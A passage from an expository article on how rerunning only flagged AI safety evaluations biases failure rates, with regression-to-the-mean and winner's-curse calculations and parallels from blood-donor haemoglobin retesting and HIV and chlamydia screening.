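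Failure probabilities differed less between prompts in Khurdi's damage data than in the 1,000-prompt example. The paper reports an intraclass correlation, which here is Var(p) divided by E[p](1 − E[p]). It is 0 if all prompts have the same failure probability and 1 if each prompt either always or never fails. It was 0.212 across the 100 pairs of model and task from the later stages of the study, compared with 0.39 in the example. An evaluation with a true rate of 5.9% and a correlation of 0.212 would have a pooled rate of about 10.4% after five reruns of each failure. Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be neither very rare nor certain, so failure probabilities could differ more in a less carefully chosen set.

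Broadwater and Broadwater's counts allow an estimate of the effect for a full safety benchmark. Qwen's failure rate was 7.5%, and 13.5% of prompts failed at least once in five runs. These two figures limit how the failures can be spread across prompts. At one extreme, about 14% of prompts fail 54% of the time and the rest never fail. At the other, about 6% always fail and the rest fail 1.7% of the time. If a team ran this benchmark once, reran each failure five times and pooled all the runs, the expected failure rate would be about 20% at the first extreme and 27% at the second. Any other spread that fits the two figures would give a rate in between. Averaging within prompts would instead give 4.6% to 6.2%.

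The same calculation for Gemma 3n E4B, whose rate was 0.63%, gives a pooled rate of 1.8% to 2.6%, roughly three to four times as high. The overstatement is smaller than Qwen's in percentage points but similar relative to the true rate. These figures depend on the judge's verdicts being correct and leave out sampling error in the counts. Sampling error matters more for Gemma because only 84 of its prompts failed.

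### From failure rates to flags

The rules above produce a rate. A team may also want a list of prompts to fix, which requires a rule for deciding which flags to keep. Medicine has two standard rules for combining two tests. The OR rule counts a patient as positive if either test is positive, while the AND rule requires both to be positive.

*A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 1,309 patients with symptoms who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten of the patients had cancer. The first test was positive for 9 of them and for 129 of the 1,299 patients without cancer. Since everyone took the second test, the data also show what would have happened if only the patients with a positive first test had taken it.

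| Who takes the second test | Rule | False positives | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | First test only | 129 | 9 of 10 |
| Only those with a positive first test | OR | 129 | 9 of 10 |
| Only those with a positive first test | AND | 63 | 8 of 10 |
| Everyone | OR | 177 | 9 of 10 |

The OR rule adds 48 false positives when everyone takes the second test, but none when only the positives do, because a patient who is already positive stays positive whatever the second result. The AND rule halves the false positives and misses one more cancer. The data include too few cancers to show how much either rule would change the share found. But the AND rule can never find a cancer that the first test missed, so Fanshawe and colleagues suggest that the OR rule is probably the better choice here.

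Doctors who retest only positive patients usually do so to remove false positives. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the practice as optimising specificity at the expense of sensitivity, and notes that it is widely used for HIV and hepatitis B and C. In a model of hepatitis testing, *One or two serological assay testing strategy* found that a second test with 99% specificity cut false positives from 1,000 to 10.

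That reduction depends on the second test making its mistakes independently of the first. When the bowel-cancer patients took the same test twice, 63 of the 129 false positives recurred, compared with about 13 if the errors had been independent. *Bayesian updating and sequential testing* warns that repeating a screening test under the same conditions, perhaps with the same person interpreting it, may not provide an independent observation. Similarly, a judge's shared errors recur when an evaluation is rerun.

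The 1,000-prompt example shows the same pattern as the medical data. Suppose the evaluator counts a prompt as a real failure if its failure probability is above 5%. The 100 fragile prompts are then real failures, and a flag on any of the other 900 is a false alarm. The table shows the average results of five rules.

| Prompts rerun | A prompt ends with a flag if | False alarms | Missed failures |
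|---|---|---|---|
| None | its first run fails | 9 | 50 |
| Flagged only, five times | any run fails | 9 | 50 |
| Flagged only, five times | its first run and at least one rerun fail | 0.4 | 52 |
| Flagged only, once | its first run and its rerun both fail | 0.1 | 75 |
| All, five times | any run fails | 53 | 2 |

Requiring at least one failure in five reruns removes almost all the false alarms and loses fewer than two real failures. Requiring a single rerun to fail removes slightly more false alarms but loses 25 real failures. The first rule is clearly better in this example, though it would do less well if real failures were rarer. No rule that reruns only flagged prompts can recover the 50 real failures that passed the first time.

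Rerunning every prompt finds nearly all of them, but an any-failure rule then also flags 53 prompts that fail only 1% of the time. Broadwater and Broadwater's count of failing Qwen prompts doubled in the same way. It would have stayed at 771 if they had rerun only the prompts that had already failed.

### Does selective rerunning inflate false alarms?

When flags apply to individual prompts, rerunning only the flagged prompts cannot add false alarms, even though it gives those prompts more chances to fail. A new false alarm would require an unflagged prompt to gain a flag, but unflagged prompts are not rerun. The final flags are therefore always a subset of the first ones. This remains true if the judge makes mistakes or the runs are not independent.

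The share of flags that are false can still rise. Suppose the 9 false alarms in the example came from a judge that misreads those responses every time, while the 50 real failures recur on half of their reruns. Before any reruns, 9 of 59 flags are false, or 15%. If a flag stands only when one rerun also fails, all 9 false alarms remain but only 25 real failures do, so the share rises to 26%. If all five reruns have to fail, the 9 false alarms remain alongside only one or two real failures, and about 85% of the flags are false.

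The suspicion also depends on some of the flags being false alarms. If any response that gives forbidden help counts as a failure, and the judge is reliable, all 59 flags are correct, and each flag the evaluator clears after a rerun is a missed failure.

The suspicion is right about flags on whole evaluations when the team pools its runs and the prompts fail at different rates. With a true rate of 5.9%, the example's first score would almost never reach an alarm threshold of 10% by chance. But if the team routinely reruns each failed prompt five times and pools the results, the score will be about 14.2%, triggering a false alarm. If the team reruns prompts only after the first score has crossed the threshold, pooling can't create a new flag, but it can preserve a chance flag that rerunning all the prompts would have cleared.

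If the threshold is 5% instead, the true failure rate is above it, and the first score will exceed the threshold about 93% of the time. A team that then reran the failed prompts and averaged the results within each prompt would get a failure rate of about 3.1% and remove the flag.

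## Why flagged evaluations look better on the second run

A team can avoid some of these errors by rerunning every prompt in a flagged evaluation, including the prompts that passed. The second score is then a fair estimate of that evaluation's failure rate, but it will usually be lower than the first, even if nobody has changed the model, because some evaluations crossed the threshold partly through bad luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

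Suppose a company runs many evaluations whose true failure rates average 5%, with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each score also has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, which is about what you'd expect from an evaluation of 120 prompts that each fail 5% of the time. The company flags any evaluation that scores above 8%. If true rates and errors are independent and normally distributed, their variances add up to 4 + 4 = 8, so the scores have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. The 8% threshold is then 1.06 standard deviations above the average, and the company flags about 14% of evaluations.

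Scores more than z standard deviations above the mean are, on average, λ(z) = φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)) standard deviations above it, where φ is the normal density and Φ the cumulative probability. Here λ is 1.57, so the average flagged score is about 4.5 points above 5%. Half of the variance in scores comes from real differences between evaluations, so on average only half of those 4.5 points reflect higher true rates. A rerun has a new error that averages zero, so its expected score equals the true rate.

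| Evaluations | Share | Average first score | Average true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Not flagged | 86% | 4.2% | 4.6% |
| All | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The unflagged evaluations were slightly lucky, and their failure rates would rise on a rerun. A team that replaces only the flagged results removes bad luck but not good luck, so its average failure rate across all evaluations is 4.7% instead of 5%.

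About 62% of the flagged evaluations would score below 8% on the rerun. Clearing many of them would be correct, since only 30% of flagged evaluations have a true rate above 8%. But in a set of 1,000 evaluations, the rerun would clear about 90 of the 144 flags, and 14 of those 90 would have a true rate above 8%. The first run would have missed another 23 such evaluations.

If an evaluation first scores x%, its expected second score is 5 + 0.5(x − 5)%. A score of 12% would fall to 8.5% on average. The accuracy of this prediction depends on the comparison group. If evaluations about weapons usually score 1% and evaluations about rudeness usually score 9%, an 8% score on a weapons test should not be adjusted towards the 5% average of the two. Errors shared by both runs don't regress because they affect both scores equally, so they count as part of the true rate in this calculation.

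### Reruns after a safety fix

Suppose the team changes the model before rerunning the flagged evaluations, and the change lowers every true failure rate by 1 point. The average score falls from 9.5% to 6.2%, an apparent improvement of 3.2 points. Even a change that had no effect would appear to remove almost a quarter of the failures.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they enrol patients because of a high reading and then measure them again after treatment. Linden (2026), in *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination*, gives the drop to expect without any treatment as

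σ(1 − ρ)λ(z),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and ρ is the correlation between first and second scores. In the example ρ is 0.5, so the expected drop is 2.2 points. Subtracting it from the observed 3.2 leaves the real effect of 1 point.

The adjustment also changes how many flagged evaluations the team needs. Linden's sample-size formula gives about 50 for an 80% chance of detecting the 1-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. A team that expected no change without a fix would plan to detect a 3.2-point change and conclude that 5 evaluations were enough.

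The expected drop comes from bad luck in the first run, so making that run more precise reduces the drop, but making the second more precise doesn't. If the team ran every evaluation four times and compared the average with the threshold, the error would halve to 1 point and the expected drop would shrink from 2.2 points to 0.8.

Linden's formula requires the team to know the average, spread and correlation, and it assumes normal curves. Normal curves only approximate failure rates, since the one in the example puts about 4% of scores below zero. A comparison group avoids these assumptions. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that without an equivalent group, regression is easily mistaken for a programme's effect.

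The unflagged evaluations are not a suitable comparison group, because their failure rates regress upwards on the second run. The same 1-point fix would therefore lower their average by only 0.6 points, from 4.2% to 3.6%. Subtracting that from the 3.2-point drop in the flagged group would still give an effect of 2.6 points. The right comparison is with flagged evaluations rerun on the unfixed model. These would average 7.2%, compared with 6.2% on the fixed model, so the real effect is 1 point.

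Comparing a treatment with a control is easier with models than with patients. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects*, a paper on pain trials, discusses crossover designs, in which each patient receives both the treatment and the control, with a break between them so that the first can wear off. This doesn't work if the treatment has a lasting effect. An evaluator who has kept the old model can run the old and new versions on every flagged evaluation without a break. It is best to run them at about the same time, so that changes in the servers or the judge affect both.

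Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, show how much it can matter to include a rerun without the fix in the comparison. They asked six open-weight models to name English and Chinese words from their definitions, and selected words that a model had failed to name in all 21 attempts. When given the first letter, the models named 61.6% of the selected English words. If this result were compared only with the 21 failures, the hint would seem to explain the whole improvement. But 20 more attempts without a hint recovered 11.2% of the English words, so the hint's effect was about 50 points. For the Chinese words, where the hint was the first character, the attempts without a hint recovered 4.5%, and the hint's effect was about 30 points.

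An earlier version of the comparison asked the models to think step by step on the retry, without a hint. This recovered 34.8% of the English words, which would have made the hint look much less useful. But that retry changed the instructions and the output format, and used 5 attempts instead of 20. An unchanged retry with 5 attempts recovered only 3.8%. A comparison run for a safety fix should use the same prompts, settings, judge and number of runs as the run on the fixed model.

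In comparisons of successive releases of a model, regression to the mean can look like a pattern in what the new version learned. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found that questions with low accuracy under the old version mostly improved, while those with high accuracy mostly got worse. It attributes this asymmetry, but not the changes by subject, to regression to the mean. The subject changes differed between model families. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics and better at law, while Qwen 3 did the reverse. Rerunning the old version would show how much of each change to expect from noise.

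Trying several fixes adds another round of selection. Suppose a team tries five fixes that do nothing, reruns a flagged evaluation once after each, and reports the lowest failure rate. Flagged evaluations have an average true failure rate of 7.2%, but the lowest of five reruns would average 4.9%. The team would report that failures had almost halved since the first run.

Even a harmful fix can appear to help if the team keeps it only when the score improves. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example in which a change does harm of size e and the measurement error has a standard deviation of e. When such a change seems to help, the measurement is too favourable by about 1.53e on average, so the change appears to bring a benefit about half as large as the harm it does.

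### Noise estimated from flagged pairs

To correct for regression to the mean, a team has to know how noisy its scores are. The usual method is to run every evaluation twice, take the difference between each pair of scores, and halve the variance of those differences. Each difference contains two independent errors, so half the variance of the differences is the variance of one error.

Manathunga, Janssen and colleagues (2026), in *When to Repeat a Biomarker Test?*, show that this method fails if only some results are repeated. They studied blood donors who had a second haemoglobin test only if the first was low, and they propose a hierarchical model that allows for this selection. An appendix derives the bias of the usual method under normal curves. With the direction reversed, so that high scores trigger the rerun, the expected estimate is

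σ²ₑ − [σ⁴ₑ / (2σ²ₜ)] × λ(z)[λ(z) − z],

where σ²ₑ is the true error variance and σ²ₜ is the total variance of the scores. The correction term is divided by twice the total variance, not twice the error variance.

In the example, σ²ₑ is 4, σ²ₜ is 8, and λ(z)[λ(z) − z] is about 0.81. The correction is therefore 16/16 × 0.81, and the estimate is about 3.2 instead of 4. It is lower because flagged evaluations have mostly unlucky first errors, which vary less than errors in general (a variance of about 2.4 instead of 4). The rerun's error keeps its full variance of 4, so the two variances sum to about 6.4, and the estimate is half of that.

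Some analysts average the squared differences without first subtracting the mean difference. This is harmless when every evaluation is run twice, because the mean difference is then close to zero. Among flagged evaluations the mean difference is 2.2 points, so this method counts the regression effect as noise and raises the noise estimate to about 5.7.

Either mistake also distorts the team's estimate of how well a fix works. With an error variance of 3.2, the team would expect flagged scores to fall by 1.8 points without a fix. They would really fall by 2.2, so a useless fix would seem to remove 0.4 points. With an error variance of 5.7, the team would expect a drop of about 3.2 points, so the same useless fix would seem to have made the model worse.

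Collecting more flagged pairs makes the wrong estimate more precise without moving it towards 4. The simplest remedy is to rerun a random sample of all the evaluations and estimate the noise from those pairs.

### The winner's curse in benchmark scores

Developers also select scores, but they usually select the good ones. If a team tries many prompts for the same model and reports the best result, that result is probably partly due to good luck, which makes the system look better than it is. This effect, called the winner's curse, has the same cause as the exaggerated failure rate of a flagged evaluation.

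*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on 14 public benchmarks. They repeatedly split each benchmark's tasks in half, ranked the models on one half, and scored them again on the other. The top-ranked model's average score differed between the halves by 2.38 points. A correction based on resampling the tasks reduced this to 0.73 points. Full benchmarks are less noisy because they have twice as many tasks. For the leaders of SWE-bench Verified, the estimated overstatement was 0.9 points, slightly more than the median margin by which new entries raised the record in 2025.

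*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where software searches for the best prompt. Its method, SIREN, takes the fixed shortlist of prompts from that search and tests them on questions the search did not use. It splits these questions at random into two halves. Scores on one half determine each prompt's weight, and scores on the other half are averaged using those weights. SIREN repeats this for ten splits and averages the results. To calculate the uncertainty, it randomly reweights the questions, allowing for their influence on both the choice of prompt and the final score.

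The main experiments covered 176 combinations of two subjects (maths and law questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro), eleven open-weight models, two search methods and four search budgets. The shortlist's best score on the full set of questions was 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points in either direction.

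That comparison favours SIREN, because the reference value uses SIREN's own weighting. That weighting is so even that the reference is close to the shortlist's average. For example, two prompts with accuracies of 30% and 25% would get weights of about 51% and 49%. The best prompt can exceed that average by being better as well as by being lucky. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the average errors were similar, at 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods were right in 165 of the 176 combinations about whether the tuned prompt beat the default. Luck therefore seems to explain little of the original 1-to-3-point gap, at least with shortlists of six or ten prompts and more than a thousand questions.

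An evaluator can still use separate data for selection and measurement. A fresh rerun of a flagged evaluation does this, so its expected score is the true failure rate. The evaluator could also use half of the prompts to decide whether to flag the evaluation and the other half to estimate the failure rate, though each half would give a noisier score.

Xu and colleagues, however, correct for a different kind of noise, the luck of which tasks a benchmark contains. They say that variation from rerunning the models or judges needs a separate assessment. A rerun of a flagged evaluation keeps the prompts and draws new responses, so the evaluator needs to measure how much results vary between runs on the same prompts.

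SIREN also has scores for every shortlisted prompt on the same questions, and a developer who has chosen one prompt can ignore the others. An evaluator who reruns only flagged evaluations has just one score for each unflagged evaluation, and can't ignore the unflagged ones because the released model will still have any faults they missed.

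## What clinics found when they retested only flagged results

Blood donation centres have retested flagged donors for years, and researchers have worked out how this affects the number of donors wrongly accepted and wrongly turned away. Before each donation, staff usually prick the donor's finger and measure haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. In most European countries a man needs at least 135 grams per litre (g/L) and a woman at least 125, because giving blood with too little haemoglobin can lead to anaemia. Readings differ from one drop of blood to the next, so many centres take another reading if the first is too low, and accept the donor if a later one passes.

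A low reading is the flag here, and the centre upholds it by turning the donor away (a deferral). Wrongful deferral is a false alarm, and wrongful acceptance is a missed failure. Evaluations flag high scores instead, so the errors run in the opposite direction here, and a donor who should be deferred is accepted only if the reading is too high. Wrongful deferral loses the centre a donation and may discourage the donor from coming back. Centres retest low readings because they assume wrongful deferral is more common than wrongful acceptance.

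### Three ways to use extra readings

Chung, Wood and Sweeting (2019), in *Biases incurred from non-random repeat testing of haemoglobin levels in blood donors*, compared three strategies:

- **Last reading:** staff take another reading only if the previous one was too low, up to a maximum of two or three, and the last one counts.
- **Average for everyone:** staff take the same number of readings from every donor and use the average.
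- **Average after selective retesting:** staff retest as in the first strategy, but use the average of all the readings they took.

The last-reading strategy overstates haemoglobin even if the device is accurate on average. Suppose a donor's true level is μ, the threshold is T, and the measurement error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Let t = (T − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations from the donor's level up to the threshold. The first reading falls below the threshold with probability Φ(t). As before, Φ is the standard normal cumulative probability and φ is the density.

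Over many first readings of this donor, the errors cancel out. Those in the passing readings contribute +σφ(t) to the average, and those in the low readings contribute −σφ(t). When staff discard the low readings and replace them with new ones, the new errors average zero, so nothing cancels the upward errors that remain. With at most two readings, the bias is therefore

σφ(t).

The bias is largest for a donor exactly at the threshold, where it is σφ(0), or about 0.40σ. For a donor two standard deviations from the threshold, it is 0.05σ.

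If staff allow a third reading, they treat the second reading as they treated the first, keeping it if it passes and replacing it if it doesn't. This adds another σφ(t) in the cases that get as far as a second reading, which are a share Φ(t) of the total. The bias becomes

σφ(t)[1 + Φ(t)],

which peaks at about 0.62σ for a donor whose true level is a quarter of a standard deviation below the threshold. Averaging the readings taken lowers the peaks to 0.20σ and 0.27σ, because a low first reading still pulls the result down after a retest. In a group of 3,704 male donors who had three readings seconds apart, the measurement error averaged 5.5 g/L. At that size, the last of up to three readings would overstate some donors' haemoglobin by about 3.4 g/L.

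The same assumptions give the chance that a centre accepts a donor, which is 1 − Φ(t)ᴷ if it allows up to K readings.

| Donor's true level | One reading | Up to two | Up to three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One σ below the threshold | 16% | 29% | 40% |
| At the threshold | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| One σ above the threshold | 84% | 97% | 99.6% |

A second reading nearly doubles the risk of accepting the donor in the first row, but it cuts the risk of rejecting the donor in the last row from 16% to under 3%. The effect on the whole population depends on how many donors are on each side of the threshold.

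### A simulated donor population

To study that effect, Chung and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets of 2,500 male donors each. True haemoglobin levels averaged 151 g/L with a standard deviation of 10, so about 5% of the men were below the threshold of 135. The standard deviation of the measurement error ranged from 1 to 11 g/L.

At every size of error, the last-reading strategy had much lower sensitivity than a single reading, so it caught fewer of the men with low haemoglobin. Its specificity was higher, and it turned away fewer of the others. Averaging two or three readings for everyone improved both sensitivity and specificity. The table shows what the same normal curves imply for an error of 5 g/L.

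| Strategy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Readings per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 75% | 96% | 1.00 |
| Last of up to two | 58% | 99% | 1.08 |
| Last of up to three | 47% | 99.7% | 1.12 |
| Average of three for everyone | 82% | 98% | 3.00 |

A centre that allowed three attempts would accept more than half of the men it should turn away. It would also be worse at distinguishing men with low haemoglobin from men with enough than a centre that took only one reading from each man. Chung and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), roughly the chance that a randomly chosen man with low haemoglobin gets a lower final result than a randomly chosen man with enough. With an error of 11 g/L, the AUC was 88.0% for one reading, 85.9% for the last of up to three, and 95.3% for the average of three. Using the last reading does worse because it discards the earlier readings,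 which carry as much information as the one it keeps.

With an error of 5 g/L, the last of up to three readings overstated the population average by 0.45 g/L. This bias would matter little to any single donor, but it was more than twice the standard error of the average, which was 0.21 g/L with 2,500 donors. As a result, the 95% confidence interval contained the true average in only 44.8% of the data sets, and this fell to 2.0% with an error of 7 g/L.

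Chung and colleagues recommend averaging several readings whenever they are available, but averaging three takes nearly three times as many finger pricks as selective retesting. For centres that can't take that many readings, they suggest considering selective retesting, with an average of up to two readings, instead of a single reading. Selective retesting had higher specificity and a slightly better AUC than a single reading, but lower sensitivity and some bias near the threshold.

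Averaging repeat readings doesn't remove an error they all share. In one set of simulations, the device read low levels too high and high levels too low, by up to half their distance from the average. A man with a true level of 134 g/L would then read about 142.5 on average. When the random error was small, the device read everyone with low haemoglobin as above the threshold, and sensitivity fell to 0% however many readings the centre took.

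Retesting can also distort an assessment of the device. Baart and colleagues tested three haemoglobin devices on Dutch donors in 2016, allowing up to three readings and using the last. Chung and colleagues reported sensitivities of 3.5% to 37% in recent work that included this study, compared with 13% to 63% in studies that did not mention selective retesting. They think retesting may partly explain the difference. But the studies also used different devices and donors, and Baart and colleagues had reported that a single reading gave comparable results. A simulation can show that retesting lowers sensitivity under its assumptions, but it cannot show how much retesting contributed to the low sensitivity in the Dutch study.

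### Retesting in 1.9 million real donors

Manathunga and colleagues estimated the effect on real donors, using the records of Vitalant, a large American blood collector. Vitalant's thresholds were 130 g/L for men and 125 g/L for women. They analyzed the first recorded visit of 1,863,158 donors between January 2017 and October 2022. The first reading was too low for 2.1% of the men and 12.2% of the women. About nine in ten of these donors had a second reading the same day, while only 12 donors who passed the first reading had a second.

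The records contain haemoglobin readings but not true levels, so Manathunga and colleagues fitted their hierarchical model to a sample of 100,000 donors. The model treats each reading as the donor's true level plus an error. They estimated that measurement error accounted for about a quarter of the variance in readings. Large errors were more common than a normal curve would predict. They then used the model to calculate the expected share of all donors whom each policy would wrongly defer or wrongly accept.

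| Policy | Men wrongly deferred | Men wrongly accepted | Women wrongly deferred | Women wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 1.56% | 0.38% | 4.72% | 2.31% |
| Retest low readings, accept if either passes | 0.23% | 0.63% | 1.06% | 3.90% |
| Average two readings for everyone | 0.99% | 0.33% | 3.36% | 1.93% |
| Retest if the chance of being eligible is 25–75% | 0.22% | 0.64% | 2.14% | 2.92% |
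| Retest if the chance of being eligible is 15–85% | 0.26% | 0.58% | 1.90% | 2.86% |

Retesting only the low readings cut wrongful deferrals by 85% among men and 78% among women. It also made the remaining deferrals more reliable. On a single reading, 54.7% of the men turned away had enough haemoglobin, compared with 18.4% after retesting.

But retesting also increased wrongful acceptances by about two-thirds in both sexes. These percentages look small because they count all donors, and most donors have plenty of haemoglobin. The estimates imply that a centre using a single reading would accept about 20% of women whose true level was too low, and that retesting would raise this to 33%. For men, the figures are 23% and 38%.

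For every 1,000 women, retesting prevents about 37 wrongful deferrals and adds about 16 wrongful acceptances. So retesting does more harm than good if accepting a woman with low haemoglobin is more than 2.3 times as bad as turning away a woman with enough. For men the threshold is 5.3. Manathunga and colleagues don't recommend a policy because they did not estimate how harmful each error is. A safety team faces the same trade-off when deciding whether a passing rerun should clear a flag, and the right answer may be different if a missed failure means releasing a dangerous model.

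Averaging two readings for every donor was the only policy that reduced both errors compared with a single reading. However, retesting only low readings produced fewer errors in total (4.96% of women, compared with 5.29% with averaging) because it prevented so many wrongful deferrals. Averaging is better only if a centre considers a wrongful acceptance at least about 1.2 times as bad as a wrongful deferral for women, or 2.5 times as bad for men. It also requires two readings from every donor, while retesting only low readings requires an average of 1.03 per man and 1.14 per woman.

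A centre gains nothing by retesting donors who passed if it accepts anyone with at least one passing reading. Taking two readings from everyone and using the higher one led to exactly the same decisions as retesting only low readings, but required almost twice as many finger pricks. The decision rule treats low and passing readings unequally even when everyone gets a second reading, so the centre also has to change how it combines the readings.

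Manathunga and colleagues varied the threshold for a single reading and found that lowering it did not give the same benefit as a second reading. A single-reading threshold that wrongly deferred as many women as averaging did would wrongly accept 3.17% of them, instead of 1.93%. Changing the threshold reduces one error by increasing the other, while a second reading adds information. Retesting low readings also did better than a single reading whose threshold was set to match either error rate from retesting, so the benefit of retesting did not come only from being more lenient.

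### Retesting the uncertain cases

The last two policies in the table use the fitted model to decide who needs a second reading. After the first reading, the model gives the probability that the donor's true level is at or above the threshold. With the 25–75% band, the centre accepts the donor if this probability is at least 75%, defers the donor if it is 25% or less, and otherwise takes a second reading. After a second reading, it accepts the donor if the probability based on both readings is at least 50%.

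For example, a man whose first reading is 128 g/L has a 63.5% chance of having a true level at or above the 130 g/L threshold, because so few men have low haemoglobin that his reading is more likely to be too low by chance. If the second reading is 132, the probability rises to 68.4% and the centre accepts him. If it is 124, the probability falls to 21.1% and the centre turns him away.

Unlike ordinary retesting, this policy gives no second attempt to a donor whose first reading is far too low, may require one from a donor who barely passes, and does not let a passing second reading automatically cancel the first. Among women, the narrow band (25–75%) led to a quarter fewer wrongful acceptances than retesting all low readings and used slightly fewer readings (1.10 per woman), but it doubled the wrongful deferrals. The wider band produced fewer errors of both kinds than the narrow one but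 used more readings (1.17 per woman). Among men, the narrow band produced almost the same error rates as retesting low readings.

Both bands still wrongly accepted more donors than a single reading did. Their final rule accepts anyone who is more likely than not to be eligible, which treats wrongly accepting a donor and wrongly rejecting one as equally bad. A centre more worried about anaemia could require a higher probability of eligibility.

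All these error rates depend on the model, since nobody checked the donors' true levels with a laboratory reference test. The wrongful acceptances are the hardest to verify because donors who passed the first reading by luck almost never had a second one. The model estimates how often this happened from the errors among donors who failed. It also assumes that the errors average zero. If the devices read every donor 3 g/L too high, the repeats would agree with the first readings and the bias would not show up in the records. The two band policies have a further advantage in the comparison, because Manathunga and colleagues used the same fitted model to run and score them.

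### The repeat-reactive rule in infection screening

Laboratories that screen blood for infections also retest flagged samples, but they don't average the results. A sample is reactive if its signal reaches the test's cut-off. Under the repeat-reactive rule, the laboratory tests a reactive sample again, usually twice, and treats it as negative if it does not react again. If it does, the laboratory runs a different, confirmatory test.

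In *Sensitivity and specificity of the new Bio-Rad HIV screening test*, Guiraud, Ciczora and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to consecutive donors at two French blood centres. They also retested samples in a "grey zone" just below the cut-off. Of 5,061 donor samples, 4 reacted at first and none reacted on repeat, so specificity rose from 99.92% to 100%. Of 1,509 samples from hospital patients, 27 came from people with HIV. Another 5 reacted falsely at first, but only 1 of them reacted again. False positives therefore fell from 16% to about 4% of the reactive hospital samples.

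The rule depends on false reactions not recurring, but sometimes they do. The two blood centres' routine HIV test, Abbott's Prism, gave false reactions for 4 of the same 5,061 donors, and all 4 persisted on repeat. Guiraud and colleagues also tested 10 samples from people who had a different virus, HTLV-1, but not HIV. One sample gave a signal of 1.46 times the cut-off, then 1.86 and 1.81 on the repeats. Something in that sample set off the test every time, so the false reaction was a shared error.

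None of the 5,061 donors had HIV, so the donor results cannot show whether the rule misses infections. A recently infected donor with a signal close to the cut-off might test reactive at first but not on the repeats. Specificity after retesting was 100%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to 99.92%.

### Positive chlamydia tests that do not repeat

Tests for chlamydia give a better idea of what happens to real infections near the cut-off. The usual tests copy the bacterium's genetic material until there is enough to detect. In 2002 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised laboratories to consider another test after a positive result, and one option was to repeat the original test. *Molecular Diagnosis of Sexually Transmitted Chlamydia trachomatis in the United States* (Harkins and Munson, 2011) collected figures on how often a positive result repeated. ProbeTec,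 Amplicor and Aptima are commercial tests, and a weak positive is a result with a signal not far above the cut-off.

| Test | First result | Positive again on one repeat |
|---|---|---|
| ProbeTec | Any chlamydia positive | 83.8% and 94.7% in two studies |
| Amplicor | Any chlamydia positive | 93.1% and 96.7% in two studies |
| Aptima | Any chlamydia positive | 97.7% |
| ProbeTec | Weak chlamydia positive | 80.8% |
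| Aptima | Weak chlamydia positive | 42–63% in two reports |
| Aptima | Weak chlamydia positive, high-prevalence population | 71.3% |

Most positives were positive again when retested, but weak positives repeated much less reliably. The share that repeated with Aptima varied widely between populations, and one likely reason is that more of the weak positives are real where more people are infected. The share therefore depends on the people tested as well as the test, so a laboratory can't assume that another laboratory's figure will apply to its own patients. Weak positives were uncommon, making up about 2% of chlamydia screens with Aptima.

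The share of positives that repeat also depends on which step the laboratory repeats. In one of the Amplicor studies, 93.1% of positives were positive again when the laboratory retested material it had already extracted from the specimen, but only 85.3% were when it made a new extraction from the same specimen, because extraction added variation. Similarly, rescoring a saved response leaves out the variation that comes from generating a new one.

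A positive result can be correct even if a repeat test doesn't confirm it. Schachter, Chow and colleagues (2006), in *Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis by Nucleic Acid Amplification Testing*, retested positive specimens with the same test and with different ones. Depending on the test, a single repeat confirmed 84% to 98% of positives. For ProbeTec, repeating the test failed to confirm 11% of the positives that more extensive testing could confirm. A laboratory that dropped every positive that failed to repeat would therefore have missed some infections.

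Additional repeats also introduce a bias, because a specimen that tests negative on the first repeat gets another chance to test positive. With ProbeTec, a second repeat raised the share of positives that were confirmed from 83.8% to 92.5%. Schachter and colleagues observed that more testing confirms more positive results. This is expected if the specimens contain small amounts of the bacterium that a test sometimes misses. But a false positive with a persistent or recurring cause would also be more likely to be confirmed, so eventual confirmation is weaker evidence of infection than confirmation on the first repeat.

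In 2014, the CDC withdrew its advice on routine retesting for chlamydia. Papp, Schachter and colleagues (2014) explained in *Recommendations for the Laboratory-Based Detection of Chlamydia trachomatis and Neisseria gonorrhoeae* that repeat tests had agreed with the first result more than 90% of the time. They still advised laboratories to consider a repeat when they had a specific reason to doubt a result. Julius Schachter co-wrote both the 2006 study and the new recommendations.

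High agreement between first and repeat results is a good reason to stop repeating a test routinely, because repeating it will rarely change the result. It is weaker evidence that the first results were correct, since a specimen contaminated before it reached the laboratory would also give two matching results.

The difference between HIV and chlamydia screening also reflects how much harm each kind of error does. A false HIV diagnosis can do serious harm, so a laboratory has good reason to repeat a reactive test before reporting it. Treatment for chlamydia is cheap and effective, while an untreated infection can cause infertility, so a wrongly cleared positive may harm the patient more than an unnecessary course of antibiotics. But in cases of suspected child abuse, a false positive could start a criminal investigation, so Papp and colleagues stress the need for highly specific tests.

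None of these chlamydia figures say how many infections the first test missed, because the laboratories repeated only the positives.

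## Checking only flagged or disputed results with a second method

A laboratory that doubts a positive result can repeat the test to see whether the result is stable. A different test can also show whether the result is correct, provided the two tests make different mistakes. In the HIV study by Guiraud and colleagues, for example, the HTLV-1 sample reacted all three times, so correcting that repeated error would take a different kind of test.

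A second method checks the verdict on the original response instead of rerunning the prompt. For example, a person might read a transcript that an AI judge marked as a failure, or compare it with the server's logs. A second AI judge is a weaker check because it may misread the response in the same way as the first.

Checking every result with a second method usually takes too long, so teams check only the flagged results, or only those on which two methods disagree. They never see the mistakes among the rest.

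### Checking only the flags

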